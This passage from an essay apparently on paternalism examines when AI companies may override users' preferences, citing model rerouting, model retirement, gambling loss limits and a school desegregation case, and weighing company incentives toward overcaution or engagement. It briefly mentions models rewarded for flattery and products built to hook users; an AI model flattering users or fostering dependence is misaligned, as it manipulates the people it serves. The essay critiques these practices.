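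Companies' incentives are another problem. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This is a normal goal, but it can make a company too cautious. In the rerouting example, the public may blame the company for any of the 50 crises it misses, while the 9,990 people it wrongly switches each bear a small loss that goes unreported. A company that protects its own interests will therefore flag more people than one that counts every user's loss equally. But wanting to keep people using its product may also lead a company to intervene too little.

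One way to check a company's motives for an override is to see whether it costs the company money. Norway's loss limit reduces the operator's income from its heaviest losers, so it is probably not a disguised way of making money. A model that thinks for longer is usually more expensive to run, which counts slightly in favour of OpenAI's motives for rerouting, though the change may also reduce its legal risk. Retiring an old model saves effort and money. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but a claim that it was made for users' own good would need better evidence.

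The conflict is sharpest when a company helped create the preference it now wants to correct. If a firm designed a product to be hard to put down, it seems perverse to let it cite users' attachment as a reason to overrule them, though excusing it from doing anything about the harm would be just as perverse. The New Kent school board, in a similar position, had to undo its own segregated system under a court's supervision.

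A software company whose product distorts its users' preferences should first stop causing the distortion. It needs no authority over its users to remove a feature that hooks them or to stop rewarding its models for flattery. Helping people who are already attached is harder. The company could offer them a gradual transition, a way to take their conversations elsewhere, or tools for setting their own limits. If it wants to overrule them, someone who does not share its interests should first examine the evidence that their preference is distorted and hear their objections.
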